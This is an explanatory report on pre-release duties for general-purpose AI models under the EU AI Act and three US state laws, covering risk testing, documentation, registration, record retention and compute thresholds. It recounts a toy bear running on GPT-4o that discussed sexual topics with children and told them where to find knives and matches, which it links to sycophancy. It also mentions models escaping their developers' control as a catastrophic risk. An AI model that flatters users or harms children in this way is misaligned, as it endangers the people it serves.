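# Regulating general-purpose AI models before release: risk testing, documentation, record retention and registration

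## What is a general-purpose model, and why regulate it separately from its uses?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, which generate text and computer code, are the best-known kind. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, China and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have placed duties on the makers of such models, in addition to rules for particular uses of AI such as hiring or lending. The details differ, but four duties recur: testing a model for risks before releasing it, documenting the results, registering the model or its maker with an authority, and keeping the records for years.

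*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, ties the legal definition of a general-purpose model to generality. The model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. In 2023, the European Parliament used the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. A model's developer, called a "provider" in EU law, trains the model and makes it available. A downstream provider is a company that builds someone else's model into its own product.

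### How developers train, adapt and release a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the structure that determines how a computer applies them to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful material, then pre-train the model on what remains. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that pre-training a language model means hiding words in passages of text, having the model predict them, and adjusting the weights when a prediction is wrong. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the correct answers. After billions or trillions of examples, the model has an internal representation of how words relate, which is useful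 for many tasks nobody trained it to do. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The developer then adapts this base model through fine-tuning, which trains it further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Developers alternate these steps with tests until the model meets their specifications, so they would do some testing even if the law did not require it.

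A model needs an interface before people can use it, and usually filters and standing instructions as well. Together, the model and these additions form an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The distinction matters because the AI Act gives model makers and system makers different duties, but few texts make it clearly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Developers add to the confusion because they often sell a model and its safety filters together as a "model".

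Release is the first time a developer makes a model available to others; the EU's legal term is "placing on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts several routes, including downloads, cloud services and the developer's own applications. A developer keeps far more control over a model it offers through an application programming interface (API) than over one whose weights it publishes. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, customers send requests and receive outputs, and the developer can monitor the traffic, update the model or cut a customer off. A model whose weights anyone can download is called "open-weight". Nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where the developer cannot monitor it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore focuses on training choices, such as data selection,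 which the developer cannot revise once the weights are public.

### One model, from developer to user

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of talking toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of the toys, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran by default on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. According to the report, the bear would discuss sexual topics at length and give advice on where to find matches or knives. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, and its usage policies require customers to "keep minors safe". It also monitors activity on its services and offers customers tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools or whether they did.

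Each party along this chain had a different view of the product and different means of correcting it:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI) | Training data, internal test results, traffic through its API | The weights, the usage rules, a customer's access |
| Downstream provider (FoloToy) | The toy's design, its audience, the instructions it gives the model | Instructions, filters, parental controls, the choice of model |
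| User (child and parents) | The toy's answers and whatever the seller discloses | The settings on offer, and whether to keep the toy |

Parents may be able to learn little about which model a toy uses. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI's name only in the fine print for another toy, a plush rocket from the company Curio, on a list of companies that might receive a child's data. They could not tell which model a third toy, the robot Miko 3, was running.

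It is harder to tell whether the bear's fault lay in the model or in the toy built on it. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* linked it to GPT-4o's sycophancy, a well-documented tendency to go along with whatever the user brings up. That tendency is a property of the model, and a toymaker can filter it but not remove it. But Curio's rocket declined most of the questions about dangerous objects. The comparison is loose, because nobody outside the companies knew exactly which models the rocket used, but it suggests that the toymaker's safeguards account for much of the difference.

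In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two makers of AlienChat, a companion app running on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the app's design, its safety settings and its instructions to the model.

OpenAI and FoloToy both acted within days. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The suspension came a day after PIRG's report, so outside testers, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, appear to have exposed the problem. FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys and began a safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). AFP then found that the company's website listed the bear as running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by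 the Chinese firm ByteDance. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its own models, but it had no control over the replacement. By December Kumma was on sale again and no longer told PIRG's testers how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

### Why product-safety law fits a model badly

Product-safety law has long covered goods such as teddy bears. In Europe, the manufacturer starts from the product's intended purpose, which includes what it is for and who will use it. The manufacturer then assesses the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse, such as a toddler chewing the bear's ear, and removes or reduces them. It keeps the design, the risk assessment and the test results in a technical file. Market-surveillance authorities take products from shops and ports, ask for the file, and order a withdrawal if the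 product fails.

American toy regulation shows how well this works for a measurable hazard. A children's toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, so an inspector needs only a sample and that limit to check for a violation. Murray and colleagues counted 498 violation notices that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued for toy shipments in the first half of 2025. Of these, 65 were for excess lead content, and the commission recommended seizure in nearly two-thirds of all 498 cases. The lead limit makes sense because everyone knows that small children handle toys and put them in their mouths.

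GPT-4o has no comparable purpose to start from. Wang and colleagues identify three things that evaluators lose when a model has no set task. First, they lose the target of the test. A bank can check a credit-scoring model against past loans whose outcomes it knows, but a language model is trained to predict words, and nobody buys it for that. Evaluators instead test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and these tests often have only a weak connection to real work. Second, they lose the limits on inputs, since users may type anything. Third, they lose much of the reproducibility of their results, because the same model behaves differently after another company has fine-tuned it or given it new instructions.

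Liability law faces a related problem. Under the American "component parts" doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable for an injury mainly when the part itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product. A court can apply that rule to a car's brake pads because the pads remain distinct from the car. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alters the component, so the court has to reconstruct who changed what and which change led to the harm.

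### Whether to regulate the model or its uses

Supporters of duties on models argue first that a fault in a widely used model can appear in every product that contains it. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a second PIRG study, from March 2026, which found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. PIRG's staff also built mock teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes and with little vetting. An authority that checks such products one at a time will always be behind. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, the category that triggers its heaviest model duties, accordingly refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

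They also argue that the developer holds most of the evidence. The Parliament's April 2023 working draft, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, justified special duties partly on the grounds that downstream companies lack control over development, which creates an imbalance of power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes system makers as dependent on assurances from upstream developers. A toymaker can send paint to a laboratory, but it cannot inspect the training data of a model it pays for by the request, or examine the version that existed before safety training. The argument has limits, because PIRG found the bear's faults by talking to it, without OpenAI's help, and FoloToy could have done the same before selling it. But outsiders cannot reconstruct how the developer built the model, what it tested and what it chose to leave alone, and the *International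 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of these points is limited for most advanced models.

When a regulator acts only on a service, it can remain unclear whether the underlying model has changed, as a 2023 case in Italy illustrates. Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT because, in its view, OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, and the service returned. According to Sun and colleagues, the company never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data behind the model.

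Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for regulating uses rather than models. They argue that harm depends on context: a children's story may be inappropriate for its readers' age, a legal brief may contain invented citations, and generated code may be insecure. A rule covering all three would have to ignore these specific risks. Regulators would then have to rely on features that models share, chiefly size and the computing power used in training, which are poor proxies for harm. A computing threshold may burden a harmless climate model while missing a small model that produces disinformation. Such rules also encourage evasion. When EU law singled out crops altered by recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to inducing mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier.

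Holding developers liable for later uses of a general-purpose model may also be unfair, because many of those uses are hard to foresee. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone.

Yet Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions: rules on uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. The strongest candidate is the risk that a model will help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. A novice can use the model directly, without going through a toymaker or bank, so there is no product to regulate, and a penalty after the event comes too late. By contrast, a rule for children's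 toys could have dealt with the teddy bear directly, whichever model was inside.

The two arguments for regulating models separately support different duties. Severe risks that come from a model's abilities justify requiring the developer to test it before release. Downstream providers know less about the model than its developer does, which justifies requiring the developer to give them information. The European Commission says this includes the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data. Products still need rules of their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that placing requirements only on general-purpose developers could give a "free pass" to specialists who build risky applications. The AI Act regulates both models and systems, so a developer that puts its own model into its own product must meet both sets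 of duties.

### The four duties and when they apply

Risk testing requires the developer to look for harms the model could foreseeably cause and to reduce those it can. This duty applies during development because the developer needs the results while it can still change the model or decide not to release it.

Documentation is the developer's written record of how it built and tested the model and which risks remain. The developer starts this record during development and, under the AI Act, must keep it up to date throughout the model's life.

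Registration means that the developer lists the model, or itself, in an official record, which is different from getting permission. The duty to register usually applies when a model is released. The EU also requires developers of the largest models to give earlier notice, within two weeks of learning that training will exceed a set amount of computation.

Retention means that the developer keeps its documents available to the authorities for a fixed period after release. The Parliament's April 2023 draft set this period at ten years, so that an investigator could still read the documents after the model had left the market.

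## Where did the duties to test, document, register and keep records come from?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included versions of all four duties, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The makers of those systems would have to manage risks, draw up technical documentation, keep it for ten years and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission took this scheme from product-safety law, which relies on a product having an intended purpose, so general-purpose models fell outside it.

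The Official Journal prints the amendments of the European Parliament (2023) beside the Commission's original wording. The Commission's column is blank next to the Parliament's several paragraphs on foundation models. The closest the Commission came to addressing these models was recital 60, which lists "pre-trained models" among the things outside suppliers sell. Those suppliers were to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies using their components.

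The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, proposed a new Article 4b in late 2022 to cover general-purpose AI systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The article let the Commission adjust the requirements later through secondary legislation. The Parliament instead wrote duties directly into the law and applied them to the model itself, before anyone builds it into a system. The Council's presidency described this contrast in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing note for national ambassadors, and thought the same concerns lay behind both approaches.

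OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the Council was finishing its text. The law firm Sidley, in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), attributed the Parliament's amendments to the recent growth of models like ChatGPT. The Parliament adopted the amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. They were not yet law. The matter went back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

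### Article 28b, clause by clause

The European Parliament's Amendment 399 added Article 28b, which set obligations for providers of all foundation models, whatever the model's size. Parliament also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", but Article 28b placed no extra duties on their providers.

Paragraph 1 required a developer to make sure that its model met the requirements before making it available, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The Parliament exempted most other open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models. No authority had to approve the model. The Parliament stated in a recital that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems, which must go through a formal conformity assessment before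 sale.

The testing duty in paragraph 2(a) required the developer to demonstrate, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This work had to start before development and continue throughout it. Afterwards, the developer had to document the "remaining non-mitigable risks".

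The European Parliament did not define "non-mitigable" or set a level of remaining risk at which a developer had to hold a model back. It did propose such a limit for the use of high-risk systems. A company planning to use one would have had to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and to refrain from using the system if it could find no plan for mitigating the risks.

Paragraph 2 mentions independent experts twice, in the clauses on risk testing and model evaluation. Both mentions follow the words "such as", so using independent experts was an example of a suitable method, not a requirement. The Parliament explained in recital 60h that expertise in assessing these models was lacking and that methods for outside auditing were still under development. It therefore relied mainly on developers' own assessments.

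Points (b) to (d) concerned how developers build models. Developers could use only datasets that they had checked for suitability and bias, and they had to follow energy standards once these existed. Point (c), the most ambitious, required "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces an output, and corrigibility is how readily they can correct it. In 2023 there was no agreed measure of either for a large language model. The Parliament told developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so what the duty required would have depended largely on standards and benchmarks that did not yet exist.

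Point (e) required technical documentation and instructions that would enable downstream providers to meet their own obligations. A recital added that a developer offering its model through an API should normally keep cooperating with those providers for as long as it supplied the service. Had this text applied to the talking teddy bear, OpenAI would have had to keep helping FoloToy manage risks, in addition to giving it usage rules. Point (f) required a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment. Point (g) required the developer to register the model in the EU database planned for high-risk systems, listing the risks it had not mitigated and explaining why.

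Paragraph 3 required developers to keep the technical documentation "referred to in paragraph 2(e)" available to national authorities for ten years after release. An earlier version cited "paragraph 1(c)" even though the duties were in paragraph 2, and the adopted text corrected this. Annex VIII still contains a wrong reference. It lists what developers must register under "Article 28b (e)", but the registration duty is in paragraph 2(g).

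Even with the corrected reference to point (e), a developer could have argued that the ten-year rule did not cover the record of non-mitigable risks. That record comes from point (a), while point (e) concerns the file that helps downstream providers. The European Parliament did not specify whether the record belonged in that file.

Paragraph 4 also required developers of generative AI to tell people when they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sidley noted that the Parliament raised the Act's maximum fines from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €40 million or 7%.

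The draft was specific enough for researchers at Stanford University to grade developers against it, but it never became law in that form.

### The negotiations of late 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of EU laws in meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, had to find a position on foundation models that the member states' governments could accept. France, Germany and Italy preferred to let developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and to apply binding rules only to uses of AI. A few days before the trilogue of 6 December, the three governments still did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

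Spain's proposal of 28 November gave the three governments part of what they wanted. The presidency told ambassadors that the text contained "only very limited obligations" and introduced codes of practice. A developer could show that it complied by following a code the Commission had approved. Otherwise, it would have to satisfy the Commission by other means. Unlike pure self-regulation, the codes were therefore backed by legal duties.

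The same proposal divided models into two tiers. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's note, every general-purpose model needed an evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. The upper tier covered models with systemic risk, indicated by more than 10^26 operations of training compute or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers in this tier also had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

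Eight days later the negotiators had a different text, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It lowered the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and removed the number of business users as an automatic indicator. It also moved the duty to evaluate models into the upper tier and required adversarial testing there, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The upper tier now covered more models, and developers of models outside it no longer had a general duty to test. They still had to record the results of their evaluations in the technical documentation, but they did not have to run any particular one.

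The 28 November draft gave developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model met the conditions for systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* started this period earlier if the developer already knew that the model would meet the conditions, so notice can now come before training ends. The proposal also replaced the Parliament's register of all foundation models with a list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission would publish. It left the ten-year retention clause out of developers' duties.

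### What became of each duty

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and it became Regulation 2024/1689 in June 2024. Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic risk. The remaining detail is in the Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), which developers may choose to sign.

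| Duty in the 2023 draft | Outcome | What applies now |
|---|---|---|
| Comply before release, including open-source models | Narrowed | Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties |
| Test for and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks | Narrowed to systemic risk | Developers of these models must evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks |
| Document non-mitigable risks | Moved to the Code | Signatories report on the remaining systemic risks to the AI Office |
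| Involve independent experts (given as an example) | Moved to the Code | Signatories use outside evaluators in some cases, for models with systemic risk |
| Check datasets for suitability and bias | Dropped as a separate duty | The documentation describes the data and how the developer checked it |
| Reach appropriate levels of predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and so on | Mostly dropped | Cybersecurity remains, for models with systemic risk |
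| Reduce energy use | Dropped as a separate duty | The documentation gives known or estimated energy consumption |
| Provide documentation to authorities and downstream providers | Kept | Applies to all models except exempt open-source ones |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped | No equivalent for models in general |
| Register every model in an EU database | Narrowed to systemic risk | The developer notifies the Commission, which publishes a list |
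| Keep documentation for ten years | Mostly moved to the Code | Signatories keep it for ten years; the Act itself binds only the EU representatives of foreign developers |
| Safeguard against illegal content (generative AI) | Dropped as a separate duty | May still form part of mitigating systemic risk |
| Summarise copyrighted training data (generative AI) | Kept and widened | The summary covers all training content, for every general-purpose model |

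The documentation duty survived best, perhaps because downstream providers need the documentation and developers already write much of it. The testing duty was narrowed the most. It now covers fewer models and, for those, fewer kinds of harm, because systemic risks must be specific to the most capable models and large in scale. The 2023 testing duty would have covered a small model that gives children dangerous advice, but Article 55 does not.

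More of the ten-year rule survives than the table may suggest. Signatories to the Code must keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for the same period whether or not the developer has signed. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from appointing a representative too. The Act therefore sets no fixed period for an EU-based developer that has not signed the Code.

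### When the duties apply, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act took effect in stages, and the EU postponed some of them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
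| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
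| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the computing threshold, the notice to the Commission and the duties to document, evaluate and mitigate remain as the EU adopted them in 2024. They also kept the starting date for model developers.

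The Omnibus changed the Code's status. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and give it general validity throughout the EU, but now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators argued that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect: following one does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

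In a larger change, the European Union made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems built on a company's own model, including those where another company in the same group made the model. The rule covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the service, but not FoloToy's bear, which national authorities would supervise. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep any documents needed to check compliance. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers cover systems, but an investigation of ChatGPT would probably produce evidence about the model too.

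Two further amendments resemble parts of Article 28b. The first allows model developers to process sensitive personal data, such as information on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2023 draft would have required them to look for bias in their data, but the Omnibus expressly creates no obligation. The second amends the rule that companies supplying components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, access and help they will provide. It explicitly names AI models among these components and makes breaches of the rule subject to fines.

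The postponement has also widened the gap between the start of the duties on models and the start of those on high-risk uses from one year to two years and four months. Model developers have had binding duties since August 2025, including a duty to give downstream providers the information they need to comply with the Act. Downstream providers that build high-risk systems will not have to meet the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later.

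## Which models and developers do the laws cover?

Most of the duties apply only to models whose training compute, the amount of computation used to train them, exceeds a set threshold. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The EU sets thresholds of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 and reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets a 10^26 threshold for its safety duties.

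### How to estimate training compute

For most large language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, chiefly the model's weights. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token.

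| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 only |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |

The smaller model is therefore a general-purpose model in the EU but falls below every frontier threshold. The larger one is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but the three state laws impose no duties for it. Training on more data could change either result. The smaller model would reach 10^25 after about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger would reach 10^26 after about 41 trillion.

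The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and an alternative based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, it used about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

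The laws also differ in which computation they count. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU rules.

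### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission added a threshold in its guidelines because it thought a complete list of qualifying abilities was not feasible. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical for models with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. The threshold was still current in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

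This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, as is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

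The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest this when it notifies the European Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has systemic risks that need managing.

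A developer that contests the classification must still meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The standard also changes over time, because "the most advanced models" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model might fail to persuade the Commission one year and succeed two years later with the same model, because competitors had released more advanced ones.

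The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### The three state laws

California enacted its law a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one three months later. The amendment added California's computing and revenue thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted the same thresholds. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that where the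 first two laws differed, Illinois generally chose the stronger version.

| State | Law | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

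All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

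A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large. An independent start-up with few sales stays below the threshold even if it has raised billions from investors.

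The revenue test also affects penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits its fines to large frontier developers. In both states, a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but does not face these fines.

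Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that "only a handful" of models met the threshold in July 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, laws written for a few companies will apply to many more within four years, although the revenue test will keep some of them out of the tier with stricter requirements.

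The laws can cover developers based elsewhere. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, while California and Illinois set no minimum level of local activity. Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. New York exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and universities doing academic research.

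The AI Act applies to any developer, wherever based, that places a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always exempt them. The European Commission treats a model as released if the developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

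A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a model's provider under EU law by clearly ruling out the model's distribution and use in the EU. Whoever then brings the model into the EU becomes responsible for it. If the toymaker FoloToy built a toy bear on such a model and sold the bear there, FoloToy would become the model's provider.

### When modifying a model makes a company its developer

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission therefore considers a company the provider of a modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original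 model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. Under the formula above, training the 405-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of the original total. A company would need to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to pass one third. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these levels and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

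A company that passes the line has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must assess and mitigate those risks itself. FoloToy's instructions and filters involved no training, so they would not have made FoloToy the provider of GPT-4o.

The one-third rule is based on how much a company trains a model, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Someone might use a tiny fraction of the original computation to fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, greatly increasing the risk. Because the rule is only indicative, the AI Office could argue that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of this, and a company that relied on the one-third figure would have reason to object.

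The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's life, not as a new model, so the developer must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

The state laws have no one-third rule. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. This seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, even though the modified model's total includes the original training run. Illinois uses shorter wording that probably has the same effect.

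### What open-source developers are excused from

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from documenting their models for authorities and downstream providers, and from appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either.

A model qualifies as open-source under the Act only if its developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, and its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Licences may include narrow safety restrictions if these are proportionate and do not discriminate. Many open-weight models may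 therefore not qualify.

The developer must not charge for the model either. The Commission interprets charging to include offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertising, or requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security. The developer may sell optional support.

The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could use this exemption, but the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model could do so only if the Commission agreed that the model posed no systemic risk. The state laws' definitions of a frontier model do not mention licences, so an open-source model trained with more than 10^26 operations also counts as one.

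### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Wang and colleagues objected that a computing threshold might burden a harmless climate model. These laws largely avoid that problem, because each covers a model only if it is also general. Wang and colleagues' other objection, that a threshold can miss a small but harmful model, is harder to answer.

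Distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", which gives the student some of the parent's abilities with relatively little computation. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training data for the 70-billion-parameter model, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. Generating that data takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, which count towards the student's total. The 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the parent do not count, because the European Commission expressly excludes them. The student's total is therefore about 7.1 × 10^24, still below the EU's upper threshold. The state laws do not mention distillation, but the parent's training operations would probably not count towards the total of a student trained from scratch under those laws either.

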